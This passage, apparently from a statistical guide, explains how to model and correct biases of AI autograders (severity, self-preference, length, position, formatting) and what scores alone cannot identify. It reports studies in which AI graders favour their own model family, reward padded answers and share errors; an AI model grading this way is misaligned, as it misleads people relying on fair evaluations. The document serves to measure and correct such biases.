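Here P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the thing being rated, δ is the item's difficulty, α is the grader's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k−1 to score k. The model subtracts α, so a larger α means a harsher grader.

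The same severity coefficient means a harsher grader in the Rasch equation than in a cumulative logit, so coefficients from the two are not interchangeable. In the Rasch equation, a severity of 1 divides the odds of each score against the score below it by 2.72. On a five-point scale, which has four such steps, it divides the odds of a 5 against a 1 by about 55. In a cumulative logit, a severity of 1 divides the odds of being above any boundary by only 2.72.

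Unlike cutpoints, the thresholds τ_k need not be in increasing order, so they can help identify a score that isn't working as a middle step. For scores of 0, 1 and 2 with τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = −1, the probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42% when the other terms are zero. With these thresholds, the middle score isn't the most likely one at any level of quality.

*Rating the Raters* looked for disordered thresholds in nine language models' ratings of social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The thresholds were in order for questions such as whether a comment was respectful, but badly disordered for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with each other on most questions, including the one on violence, so agreement between graders is weak evidence that a rating scale works. A cumulative logit fitted to such data would force the cutpoints into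 order, and the problem would appear as a narrow gap between them, which is easier to overlook.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same equation for five-point ratings of summaries, where δ is the quality being assessed, and fits it separately to human and machine raters. Each fit has its own zero point, so we can't compare severities between the fits to tell whether machines are harsher than people overall. That comparison requires a joint fit or a common anchor.

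### Choices between two responses

When a grader picks the better of two responses, the usual regression is the Bradley–Terry model, a logit with one strength per AI model:

logit P(A preferred to B) = θ_A − θ_B

Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the model for pairwise choices is the Rasch equation for pass-or-fail answers, with a second competitor in place of the item. A grader's constant severity also cancels here, so it cannot be estimated from pairwise choices. Katoch and colleagues observe that these choices also cannot show that both responses are bad. If graders may declare a tie, the outcome has three ordered categories, which a cumulative logit can model.

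Katoch and colleagues combine pairwise choices with rubric scores by using the same θ in both equations. Models with only one kind of data can then share a ranking with the rest, provided both kinds of grading measure the same quality. Their method raises each likelihood to the power 0.5, which would be a poor default for a Bayesian analysis because it discards half the information and makes credible intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Multiplying the two full likelihoods avoids this if the grades are independent given the effects in the regression.

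Bradley–Terry also forces a consistent ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 in log-odds, so A must lead C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If each of those wins happens 70% of the time over equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

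Dubois and colleagues instead give each pair its own effect:

logit P(first model preferred) = β₀ + pair effect + grader effect

The β₀ and grader terms allow for a tendency to choose whichever model is listed first. Each pair effect can vary separately, so the pair effects can reproduce a cycle. But their number grows quickly as models are added. Ten models need 45 pair effects, compared with 9 independent strengths under Bradley–Terry. The pair effects also do not provide a single capability for each model.

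Cycles also appear by chance. If three models are equally good and each pair has an odd number of comparisons, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. An analyst should therefore count the share of posterior draws in which the pair effects form a cycle, rather than rely on raw win rates. A compromise is to keep the Bradley–Terry strengths and add a deviation for each pair, with partial pooling towards zero. The regression then estimates a capability for every model and departs from a consistent ranking only where the comparisons support it.

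## How are self-preference, length bias and other grader biases modelled?

A severity term shifts all of a grader's scores by the same amount. Many other biases also depend on which model wrote the response, how long it is, where it appears in the prompt, how good it is, or which question it answers. Each needs its own term, as well as data in which the bias varies separately from quality.

| Bias of grader j | Change to the regression | Data that identify it |
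|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Extra term s_j for its own model | Several graders marking the same models, including people |
| Length | Slope λ_j on the difference in length | Human choices on the same pairs, or responses edited for length |
| Position | Term that changes sign with the order | Each pair shown in both orders |
| Scale use | Own cutpoints, or a multiplier a_j on quality | Responses of widely varying quality, marked by several graders |
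| Item | Extra term for each grader and item | Several responses to each item, marked by several graders |

### Self-preference

An autograder may score its own responses higher than other models' responses because they are better, so a gap between these scores doesn't by itself show self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports this gap for ten autograders. Kimi K2.6 scored its own responses 1.09 points higher on average and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

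To see what scores can identify, suppose autograders A and B both mark responses from models A and B. Let θ be a model's capability, g a grader's leniency, and s_A and s_B the extra log-odds that each autograder gives its own model. The linear predictors are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Autograder A | β₀ + g_A + θ_A + s_A | β₀ + g_A + θ_B |
| Autograder B | β₀ + g_B + θ_A | β₀ + g_B + θ_B + s_B |

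Model A leads model B by θ_A − θ_B + s_A under autograder A and by θ_A − θ_B − s_B under autograder B. Subtracting the second lead from the first cancels the capability terms and leaves s_A + s_B, the sum of the two self-preferences.

Only the sum of the two self-preferences, s_A + s_B, can be estimated from these scores. If autograder A puts model A ahead by 0.8 and autograder B rates the two models equally, the sum is 0.8. The models could be equally good and only autograder A biased, or model A could lead by 0.8 and only autograder B be biased. More scores from the same two autograders can't distinguish these cases, but human grades can if the people grading aren't biased towards either model. If they put model A ahead by 0.3, then s_A is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and s_B is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

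Dubois and colleagues give every pairing of grader and model its own coefficient. Their simulated example adds a second autograder, from model B's family. Their main evidence for self-preference is that autograder A has a higher coefficient for model A than for model B. They say a firmer conclusion needs more data because the two credible intervals partly overlap.

This comparison uses only the first row of the table above, so it may include some of the real gap between the models. The pairing coefficients can absorb part of that gap even though the equation has a separate term for it. Calculating the difference between the two rows in every posterior draw would be better, and would also give a single interval to report. Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the estimates differ. For example, independent estimates of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3,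 have overlapping 95% intervals, yet the interval for their difference runs from 0.17 to 1.83. Florence's own scores are also in the data, so she could estimate each autograder's self-preference separately.

In real data, the choice of comparison can greatly change the estimated bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between one another's responses to 194 prompts. No model judged its own responses, so the 9,312 choices measure favouritism towards a family. Comparing each autograder's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi a bias of about zero. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with model strength. Comparing how different autograders treated the same family instead gave Qwen and Yi the same bias,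 7.6 points. By this measure, all four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma).

The second comparison works because an autograder's severity cancels out when it chooses between two responses. However, it measures each autograder against others that also have favourites. When Gemma favours its own family over Llama, the other autograders as a group choose Llama's responses less often, which makes Llama look more biased as a grader. If own-family favouritism were the only difference between the autograders, Llama's own bias would account for only about 1.3 of its 3.4 points.

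Awuni and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, in which sharing a model family with the grader added 0.27 to the log-odds that a response was preferred. Controlling for quality, length, style and other factors raised the coefficient to 0.30. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict changed the coefficient only from 0.37 to 0.38, so differences in quality that people noticed do not explain the effect.

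Text from an autograder's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for predictability did reduce the own-family coefficient, from 0.30 to 0.12. Predictability may be why autograders favour text from their own family, though, so the smaller coefficient doesn't mean that most of the bias has gone away. An analyst who wants to correct for the whole bias should leave predictability out of the regression.

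Another design uses human scores as a predictor. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models, which also served as the autograders. Three people scored each response on the relevant qualities. In simplified form, their regression is

autograder's score = leniency_j + b_j × human score + γ_j (if its own response) + family term + error

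GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the human scores predicted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down.

The leniency term is essential for separating self-preference from a grader's general leniency. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as an autograder's score for its own response minus a "gold" judgement of that response. This subtraction removes the effect of the response's quality, but by itself it does not remove any general leniency. Spiliopoulou and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of this kind for the same reason.

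Their own regression has a different weakness, because it treats the average human score as the response's true quality. The human scores were noisy, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.28 (although all three people gave the same score 81% of the time). This noise flattens the slope on the human score, b_j, so the regression only partly adjusts for quality. If an autograder also writes better responses than the other models, γ_j absorbs part of that difference in quality, which then looks like self-preference. This may have inflated the self-preference estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A joint regression can reduce the problem by treating quality as unknown and the human scores as imperfect measurements of it.

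### Length

For choices between two responses, Dubois and colleagues add a slope for each grader:

logit P(first response preferred) = β₀ + pair effect + grader effect + λ_j × length difference

The length difference is the first response's length minus the second's, in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the slope is 0.3 per 100 tokens, a response that is 150 tokens longer gains 0.45 in log-odds, which raises an even chance of winning to 61%. Partial pooling pulls the graders' slopes towards a common average. In the simulated example, the slope is positive and is largest for the autograder.

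Separate slopes are useful because autograders differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four autograders using mixed-effects regressions and found length bias in all but Skywork.

Longer answers may be better, because a model that covers every part of a question tends to write more than one that skips half of it. The length slope then combines a reward for completeness with a preference for padding, and subtracting the whole length effect penalises the more thorough model.

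One option is to compare the autograder's length slope with a human one. If both judge the same pairs and respond equally strongly to quality, subtracting the human log-odds from the autograder's cancels response quality and leaves a constant plus (λ_autograder − λ_human) × length difference. Suppose the autograder's slope is 0.5 per 100 tokens, the human slope is 0.3, and model A's responses are 150 tokens longer than model B's. Removing the autograder's whole slope would lower A's log-odds of being preferred by 0.75, while removing only the excess over the human slope would lower them by 0.30. People may also be biased towards long answers, in which case this correction removes too little.

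The other reply is to edit the length experimentally. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. An unbiased autograder should call these ties. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one:

| Autograder | Preference for the padded response |
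|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the first two could easily be zero. These autograders date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

In another 25 pairs, the shorter response was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five autograders chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Llama and the two Geminis therefore reward both completeness and padding, and a slope fitted to ordinary responses would combine the two effects. An evaluator could add padded pairs to the regression's data and fit a separate slope for them. The two responses in each padded pair have nearly the same quality, so that slope would estimate the effect of padding alone.

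Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define bias using a similar principle in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They call an autograder biased if changing something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict while quality stays fixed. Under this definition, failing to notice a factual mistake is an error but not a bias. The distinction is useful here because both errors and biases can produce a length slope when the model is fitted to unedited responses. For instance, an autograder might score long answers higher because it misses mistakes in them more often.

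Both replies also apply to formatting. Soumik found that autograders preferred text with markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, by 0.10 for GPT-4o and by 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four autograders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large enough to suggest that readability doesn't fully explain the autograders' preference.

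### Position

Position bias is easier to separate from quality, because an evaluator can swap two responses without changing either. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use this in a Bayesian regression for choices with ties. Let θ measure how strongly an autograder prefers response A to response B, and β its preference for whichever response comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

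A shown first: 2θ + 2β

B shown first: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two gives 4θ and subtracting them gives 4β. If A always comes first, we can estimate only the sum θ + β. Dubois and colleagues' equation for pairs has the same problem if one model is always listed first.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to three autograders' choices between news summaries. The last column converts their estimates into the chance of choosing the first of two equally good summaries, leaving out ties:

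| Autograder | Estimated β | Chooses the first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% |

DeepSeek's credible interval included zero. The raw counts support the extreme result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the second summary both times in 794 of the 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order of the summaries.

The exact sizes are less certain. In a test on simulated data, the method estimated β at 1.40 for an autograder whose true β was 2.0. That estimate is 30% too low, although Zhang and colleagues describe the recovery as accurate. The error is perhaps due to the approximations the method uses to update its estimates after each comparison. The estimates for real autograders may also be too small.

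Including position bias in the model improved predictions of new labels. It multiplied the average predictive probability of a comparison's labels by about 1.7 on simulated data and by about 1.14 on the news summaries, where GPT-4o-mini was the only autograder.

BayesJudge also estimates how each human rater's labels differ from the underlying verdict. Adding the autograder raised accuracy in predicting a left-out expert's labels from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Average accuracy across the three experts and five crowdworkers fell from about 59% to 51%. The autograder had moved the estimated consensus towards the experts. That may be an improvement if the experts are right, but an analyst who wants human grades as the anchor has to decide whose grades count and build that into the regression. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, BayesJudge predicted 71.3%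 of left-out human labels, against 67.2% for the best alternative, but the test set was so small that the difference is about five labels.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that swapping could identify length bias in the same way, but this looks like a mistake. If response A is longer, an autograder biased towards longer responses will favour A in both orders, so the length effect keeps the same sign and swapping does not separate it from θ.

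Averaging the two orders also does not fully undo a strong position bias. Suppose A would beat B 88% of the time without the bias (a log-odds of 2). With Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated bias, A wins 6% of the time when shown first and 99.9% when shown second, so its average win rate is 53%. A regression can still recover the log-odds of 2 from enough pairs, but each verdict contains very little information about quality.

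Estimates of position bias vary greatly between studies. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of pairs had a different winner when the order of the responses was swapped. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this, because an autograder that chooses A with probability p in either order gives different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 and called it negligible. That test used two identical responses and allowed ties, so a biased autograder could show no bias by marking identical texts as a tie. Pairs of different but similarly good responses are a better test.

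### Scale use and discrimination

Some graders avoid the ends of the scale or use only a few scores, which a severity term can't describe. In the study of ten autograders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality they rated.

One solution is to give each grader its own cutpoints in the cumulative logit:

logit P(score ≤ k) = c_jk − φ

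If each grader has its own cutpoints, a grader who almost never awards a 10 has a very high last cutpoint, while the other cutpoints can stay where they are. A ten-point scale requires nine cutpoints per grader, many with little data, so partial pooling towards a shared set is sensible. As with the intercept, the regression also needs a constraint to keep a grader's cutpoints separate from the severity term.

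A cheaper solution adds one number per grader, a discrimination factor a_j that multiplies quality. A grader with a high a_j reacts strongly to differences in quality, and one with an a_j near zero gives good and bad responses nearly the same scores. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use this factor in what they call a latent measurement model, for choices between candidates A and B:

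logit p_ijc = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error

Here p_ijc is the probability that autograder j gives to A winning on item i under condition c, taken from the model's output probabilities, not its final verdict. The panel's shared preference on that item is q_i, and b_j is the autograder's general tendency towards A. Each condition, such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric, has an effect δ_c shared by all autograders and an extra effect κ_jc specific to each one.

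Because a_j and q_i are both unknown and multiply each other, the model is no longer strictly a generalised linear model, though Bayesian software can fit it in the same way. Doubling every q_i and halving every a_j would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ba and colleagues fix the geometric mean of the a_j at 1. They fit the model by penalised least squares, which gives single estimates rather than a posterior. The penalty pulls a_j towards 1 and the other terms towards 0, much as normal priors would.

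The panel's shared preference can be wrong. On 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, the majority of 17 autograders disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time. In one comparison, every autograder preferred the response that the person had rejected. A high a_j therefore means that an autograder follows the panel closely, including any bias the panel shares. A risk score based on the fitted regression still helped identify doubtful verdicts. The error rate was 19.5% in the half of the comparisons that the score ranked safest.

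Leaving out discrimination can create false self-preference. Suppose model A is better than model B by 1 on the quality scale. Autograder A has a discrimination of 1.5, autograder B has 0.5, and neither favours its own model. Model A then leads by 1.5 under autograder A and by 0.5 under autograder B, and the difference of 1.0 looks like self-preference. The two explanations can't be distinguished using scores from only two models and two autograders, but they can with scores for more models, because high discrimination widens every gap between models, while self-preference raises only the score of the autograder's own model.

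The same applies to length. If longer responses are better and an autograder's scores rise more with quality than human scores do, its length slope will be steeper than the human one even if it does not reward padding.

### Biases tied to particular items

A grader may be harsh on one question and generous on another. To model this, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and question, alongside a term for each question's difficulty. Their simulated data have four questions, which two models each answer 25 times, and every grader scores every answer. The questions differ in difficulty, but the grader–question terms are small and uncertain.

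The repeated answers make it possible to distinguish a grader's unusual severity on an item from an unusual reaction to one response. Grader–item terms cancel from the comparison between models on the log-odds scale when both models answer every item equally often and the same graders mark every answer, but not when the models answer different items.

For large evaluations, grouping items by type may be more practical. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told two autograders to ignore style. Llama 3.3 70B still deducted an average of 1.90 points out of 10 from the informal essays, and Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20. Most penalties in mathematics and programming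 were close to zero.

A single style penalty for each grader would therefore be too small for essays and too large for code. The regression needs a style effect that varies with both the grader and the type of item. Part of the difference between subjects may come from the grading scale, since both autograders gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks. An ordinal regression, which allows for the limits of the scale, might find a smaller difference. Rewriting an essay in slang may also weaken its argument in a way that rewriting a calculation does not. Measuring that would require human grades for both versions.

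## What can the scores alone never tell apart?

However many scores two autograders give to each other's models and their own, the scores determine the sum of the two self-preferences but not each one separately. Statisticians say the sum is identified, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it without help from the prior. Some much simpler quantities, including the capability of a single model, are not identified either.

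### The missing zero point

Suppose the linear predictor is a model's capability minus a grader's severity. The two columns below fit any set of scores equally well:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of model A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Capability of model B | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Severity of grader 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Severity of grader 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Version 2 adds 3 to every number, but all four linear predictors stay the same. Grader 1's linear predictor for model A, for example, is 2.0 in both versions. The scores therefore cannot show whether ordinary graders scored ordinary models or harsh graders scored excellent ones. The models differ by 0.5 and the graders by 2.0 in both versions, so these differences are identified.

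A Bayesian regression returns an answer anyway, because the priors favour some combinations of values over others. *Unidentified*, a worked example in Bayesian statistics, has data that depend only on the sum of two unknowns. Each unknown has a prior standard deviation of 10. Knowing the sum exactly reduces this to 10/√2, or about 7, and more data cannot reduce it further. The reduction can wrongly suggest that the data contain information about each unknown separately. One warning sign is a strong negative correlation between the two unknowns across posterior draws. *Problematic Posteriors*, in the manual for the widely used Bayesian program Stan, describes the cause as a ridge, a line of combinations that fit about equally well. Ridges also make sampling slow and unreliable.

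The usual solution is effect coding, which makes the grader effects sum to zero. Other options are to fix one parameter, as Stan's *Collinearity of predictors in regressions* suggests, or to give the abilities a standard normal prior, as in Stan's *Item-response theory models*. These choices set a zero point without adding information about the graders. With a sum-to-zero constraint, capability means capability as marked by the average grader on this panel. If a team replaces one of four graders with someone 2 log-odds harsher, every model's estimated capability falls by 0.5 log-odds, although no model has changed. Capabilities estimated with different panels are therefore not comparable without some link between the panels.

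### Graders with no work in common

Even differences between models can be unidentified if the grading is badly arranged. Suppose grader 1 marks only model A, grader 2 marks only model B, and A scores 1.2 log-odds higher than B. More grading on this plan can't separate the models' contribution to the 1.2 from the graders'. A sum-to-zero constraint doesn't help, because it sets the graders' average bias to zero but leaves the gap between them free.

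The priors then determine the result. If every model and grader effect has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the regression splits the 1.2 evenly and estimates A's lead at 0.6. Halving the prior standard deviation for the graders raises the estimate to 0.96 with the same scores. Even with unlimited scores, the 95% credible intervals are wide (−1.4 to 2.6 with the first prior and −0.3 to 2.2 with the second).

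Software that reports single estimates may give less warning. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a guide to the Rasch program Facets, explains that the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions when the data fall into disconnected groups. The standard errors and fit statistics still look normal, but only comparisons within a group are valid.

In exams, this can happen when pairs of raters never change partners. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to change the plan. The same problem arises when a team tests an old model, upgrades its autograder, and then tests a new model.

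Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes an exam in which each candidate answers one of several prompts. Once grading is over, the groups that answered different prompts can be compared only by making an assumption. If the analyst assumes that the groups are equally able on average, the regression attributes a group's high scores to an easy prompt. If the analyst fixes the prompts' difficulties instead, the regression attributes the same scores to abler candidates. Equal ability may be a fair assumption when an examiner assigned the prompts at random, but assuming that two AI models are equally capable would defeat the purpose of comparing them.

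Overlapping assignments avoid the need for such an assumption. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that collecting several ratings per response isn't enough if some responses are scored by only one group of raters. Partial overlap is enough to put everyone on one scale, as in the British physicians' exam, but *Judging Plans and Facets* notes that it gives less precise estimates than a full plan. If each score has a random error of 1 point and two graders share only four responses, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.71 points. With 50 shared responses, it is 0.2 points.

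A team that upgrades its autograder can create overlap by running the new one on some of the old model's responses.

### Biases that every grader shares

Overlap between graders cannot reveal a bias that they all share. Suppose every grader adds 0.5 log-odds to model A's scores because its answers sound confident. The regression then estimates A's capability as its true value plus 0.5, and the graders' agreement makes the estimate look more trustworthy.

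Autograders do make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 labelling tasks to nine autograders. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two autograders' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth gives

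k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391)

The nine autograders are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same average correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of autograders would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Some of this correlation may come from hard tasks, which need not favour any model. But the errors were also skewed towards "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the mistakes on the tasks that all nine got wrong, though it was the correct label for only 16.5% of tasks overall. A model whose outputs often led to that mistake would be at a disadvantage with every grader on the panel.

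Choosing autograders from different companies may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent. When the same Qwen3 autograder voted repeatedly, they found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared autograders with people who rated the same samples of model behaviour. The autograders' verbosity ratings correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This may just mean the autograders were better at judging length. More worryingly, their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while the human ratings did not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the match. Averaging over autograders, checking their agreement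 or reversing the order of responses would not have revealed it.

### What a human anchor repairs

Human grades can expose biases that autograders share. The analyst sets the average human severity to zero and assumes that people favour no model. Capability then means quality by human standards, and the autograders' shared bias towards model A over model B is A's lead in their grades minus its lead in the human grades. This requires human grades for both models, because with grades for A alone the analyst can correct for the autograders' general severity but cannot tell whether they favour A over B.

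| Repair | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero constraint | The zero point | Gaps between disconnected groups, shared biases |
| Overlapping assignments | Comparisons across groups | The zero point, shared biases |
| Human anchor | The zero point, autograder biases on models that people also graded | Biases of the people |

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating human scores as "a form of ground truth". Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are more cautious. They note that AI companies often hire raters through crowdsourcing or for short projects, and that a few unusual raters can distort the results of a small pool. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that people may struggle to judge very long or complex outputs, which are becoming more common.

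If human graders are equally harsh on every model, their harshness cancels when models are compared, but a preference for one model does not. Suppose people add 0.4 log-odds to model A because its answers are longer, and autograders add 0.7. The regression then estimates an autograder bias of 0.3 and overstates A's lead by 0.4. An autograder that ignored length would seem biased against A by 0.4. The regression can therefore measure how autograders differ from people, but not which is right. Where an answer key exists, it is a better reference than human opinion.

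### Redundant parameters in the published regression

The scores can't determine every parameter in the ordinal regression that Dubois and colleagues published, because the intercept and all the cutpoints can shift together without changing the predicted scores. The priors resolve this by giving the intercept a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first cutpoint a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.2.

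The scores determine the distance between the intercept and the first cutpoint, but not either value on its own. If this distance differs from its prior expectation of 4, the intercept absorbs 96% of the difference and the cutpoint barely moves. The first cutpoint's fitted value of −4.07 therefore mostly reflects the prior. Even unlimited scores would reduce its standard deviation only from 0.2 to 0.196. The scores do determine the gaps between cutpoints, so conclusions about uneven steps in a rubric still hold.

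The redundancy in the self-preference regression matters more. The regression has an intercept, effects for three graders (Florence and two autograders), an effect for the two models, and a separate coefficient for each of the six pairings of grader and model. Apart from the cutpoints, it uses ten free coefficients to describe six pairings. Because the pairing coefficients are unconstrained, we can add 0.5 to model A's main effect and subtract 0.5 from its three pairing coefficients, then subtract 0.5 from model B's main effect and add 0.5 to its three pairing coefficients, without changing any prediction.

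Suppose unlimited scores show that A leads B by exactly 1.4 log-odds under every grader. With Dubois and colleagues' priors, the model coefficient, doubled to give the full gap, has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a 95% credible interval from −0.3 to 2.7. The pairing coefficients account for the other 0.2. An analyst who looked only at the model coefficient would conclude that B might be better, even though A's lead is certain from the scores.

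The solution is to report contrasts, which are differences between whole linear predictors. In each posterior draw, the analyst adds up all the terms for A under a given grader and subtracts all the terms for B. The result is 1.4 in every draw. If A's lead varies by grader, the analyst can report it for each one, average it over the panel, or use only the human contrast. The self-preference contrast from the previous section can also be reported, because the main effects cancel.

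Another solution is to make the pairing coefficients sum to zero for each grader and for each model. This leaves six free coefficients for the six pairings, and the model coefficient then measures A's average lead.

### Why three score levels are harder than two

The regressions so far assume that a grader's errors follow a particular equation. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, which appeared at the statistics conference AISTATS in 2026, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) study what the scores can show without that assumption. They assume that every response has a true score, and they describe a grader by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the grader assigns each possible score to a response with a given true score. They aim to rank models by their average true score using unlimited grades but no answer key.

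They make two assumptions. Constancy means that a grader has the same confusion matrix for every model. Monotonicity means that the better a response truly is, the less likely the grader is to give it the lowest score. If there are only two possible scores, monotonicity just requires the grader to do better than chance.

These assumptions are enough to rank models on pass-or-fail grades. Suppose the grader passes 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. A model with 60% good responses then has a pass rate of 60%, and one with 50% has a pass rate of 55%. In practice we don't know the grader's two rates, but as long as it passes good responses more often than bad ones, a model with more good responses has a higher pass rate. The scores therefore identify the order of the models, but not the size of the gap between them. In this example, a five-point gap in pass rates reflects a ten-point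 gap in good responses, but with a nearly perfect grader it would reflect a gap of less than six points.

The ranking is still identified if autograders score their own responses differently from those of other models, provided there are at least two autograders and four models. The analyst judges each autograder's responses using only the other autograder's scores. To put both sets of scores on one scale, the analyst measures each model's position relative to two models that are not autograders.

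Vossler and colleagues use a geometric argument to prove that the same assumptions are not enough when there are three or more possible scores. With three scores, any mixture of them is a point in a triangle, called a simplex, whose corners represent a grader giving only 1s, only 2s or only 3s. The three points supplied by the grader's confusion matrix represent the mixtures of scores it gives to poor, middling and excellent responses, and they form a smaller triangle. A model's scores are a blend of these three mixtures, so its point lies inside the smaller triangle, closer to the corner for the kind of response it produces most.

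With unlimited scores, we would know exactly where the models' points are, but not which smaller triangle encloses them, because many different triangles could. If we raise the corners of the smaller triangle to heights of 1, 2 and 3 and stretch a flat sheet across them, the height of the sheet above a model's point is that model's average true score. Moving a corner tilts the sheet, which can change which of two models has the higher average. If the scale has only two scores, the triangle becomes a line segment and the sheet becomes a sloping line. Moving the ends of the segment changes the slope, but monotonicity prevents the slope from reversing, so the order of the models stays the same.

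A numerical example shows how the reversal happens. A grader gives every poor response a 1, every excellent response a 3, and 60% of middling responses a 2. It may be lenient on the remaining middling responses (10% get a 1 and 30% get a 3) or harsh (30% get a 1 and 10% get a 3). Both kinds of grader satisfy both assumptions, and both could have produced these scores:

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Average score | True average if lenient | True average if harsh |
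|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 42%, 12%, 46% | 2.04 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Model D | 26%, 48%, 26% | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.16 |

Model C is better if the grader is lenient, and model D is better if it is harsh. D gives far more middling responses, so the true average inferred from its scores depends more on how the grader treats such responses. Merging two of the scores afterwards does not always solve this. Vossler and colleagues show that even a ranking of models by the share of their responses with a given true score can be unidentified.

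They also prove that adding graders doesn't remove the problem, but their proof uses only each grader's overall score distribution and ignores which scores different graders gave to the same response. If at least three graders make independent errors, their pattern of agreement can reveal their confusion matrices, which is the idea behind Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. The theorem is therefore narrower than it sounds, but the nine autograders' shared mistakes suggest that independence is a poor assumption for autograders.

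Some rankings can fail, as the theorem shows, but many will not. If one model gets mostly 1s and another gets mostly 3s, their order is the same under almost any reasonable grader. When Vossler and colleagues varied their priors for the graders' errors, the rankings on several real benchmarks barely changed.

The two assumptions can also fail. Fiedler's autograder violated constancy because it could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another. Without monotonicity, the scores are equally consistent with a grader that systematically prefers worse responses. In one of Vossler and colleagues' tests, a prior that allowed this produced a ranking that correlated at −0.89 with the true one.

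### Why an ordinal regression still gives a ranking

An ordinal regression will rank models C and D from these same scores without human grades. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the regression's additive form is an extra assumption that replaces the missing information. Under proportional odds, models differ only by a shift along the latent scale, so a better model must get more scores above 1 and more scores above 2.

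Models C and D don't follow this pattern. D has more scores above 1 (74% against 58%) but fewer above 2 (26% against 46%), so no single shift can reproduce both differences. The regression still fits a single shift, a compromise between the two differences that puts C slightly ahead. With enough scores, it would put C ahead with near certainty, even if the grader were harsh and D were truly better. The credible interval covers uncertainty about the size of the shift, but not about whether a shift is the right way to describe the difference between the models.

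An analyst can check for this case by comparing the models' score distributions under each grader. If one model gets more of both the highest and the lowest scores, the ranking depends heavily on the additive form. A consistent pattern is reassuring but not conclusive, because a grader that gives most middling responses a 3 could still reverse the true order.

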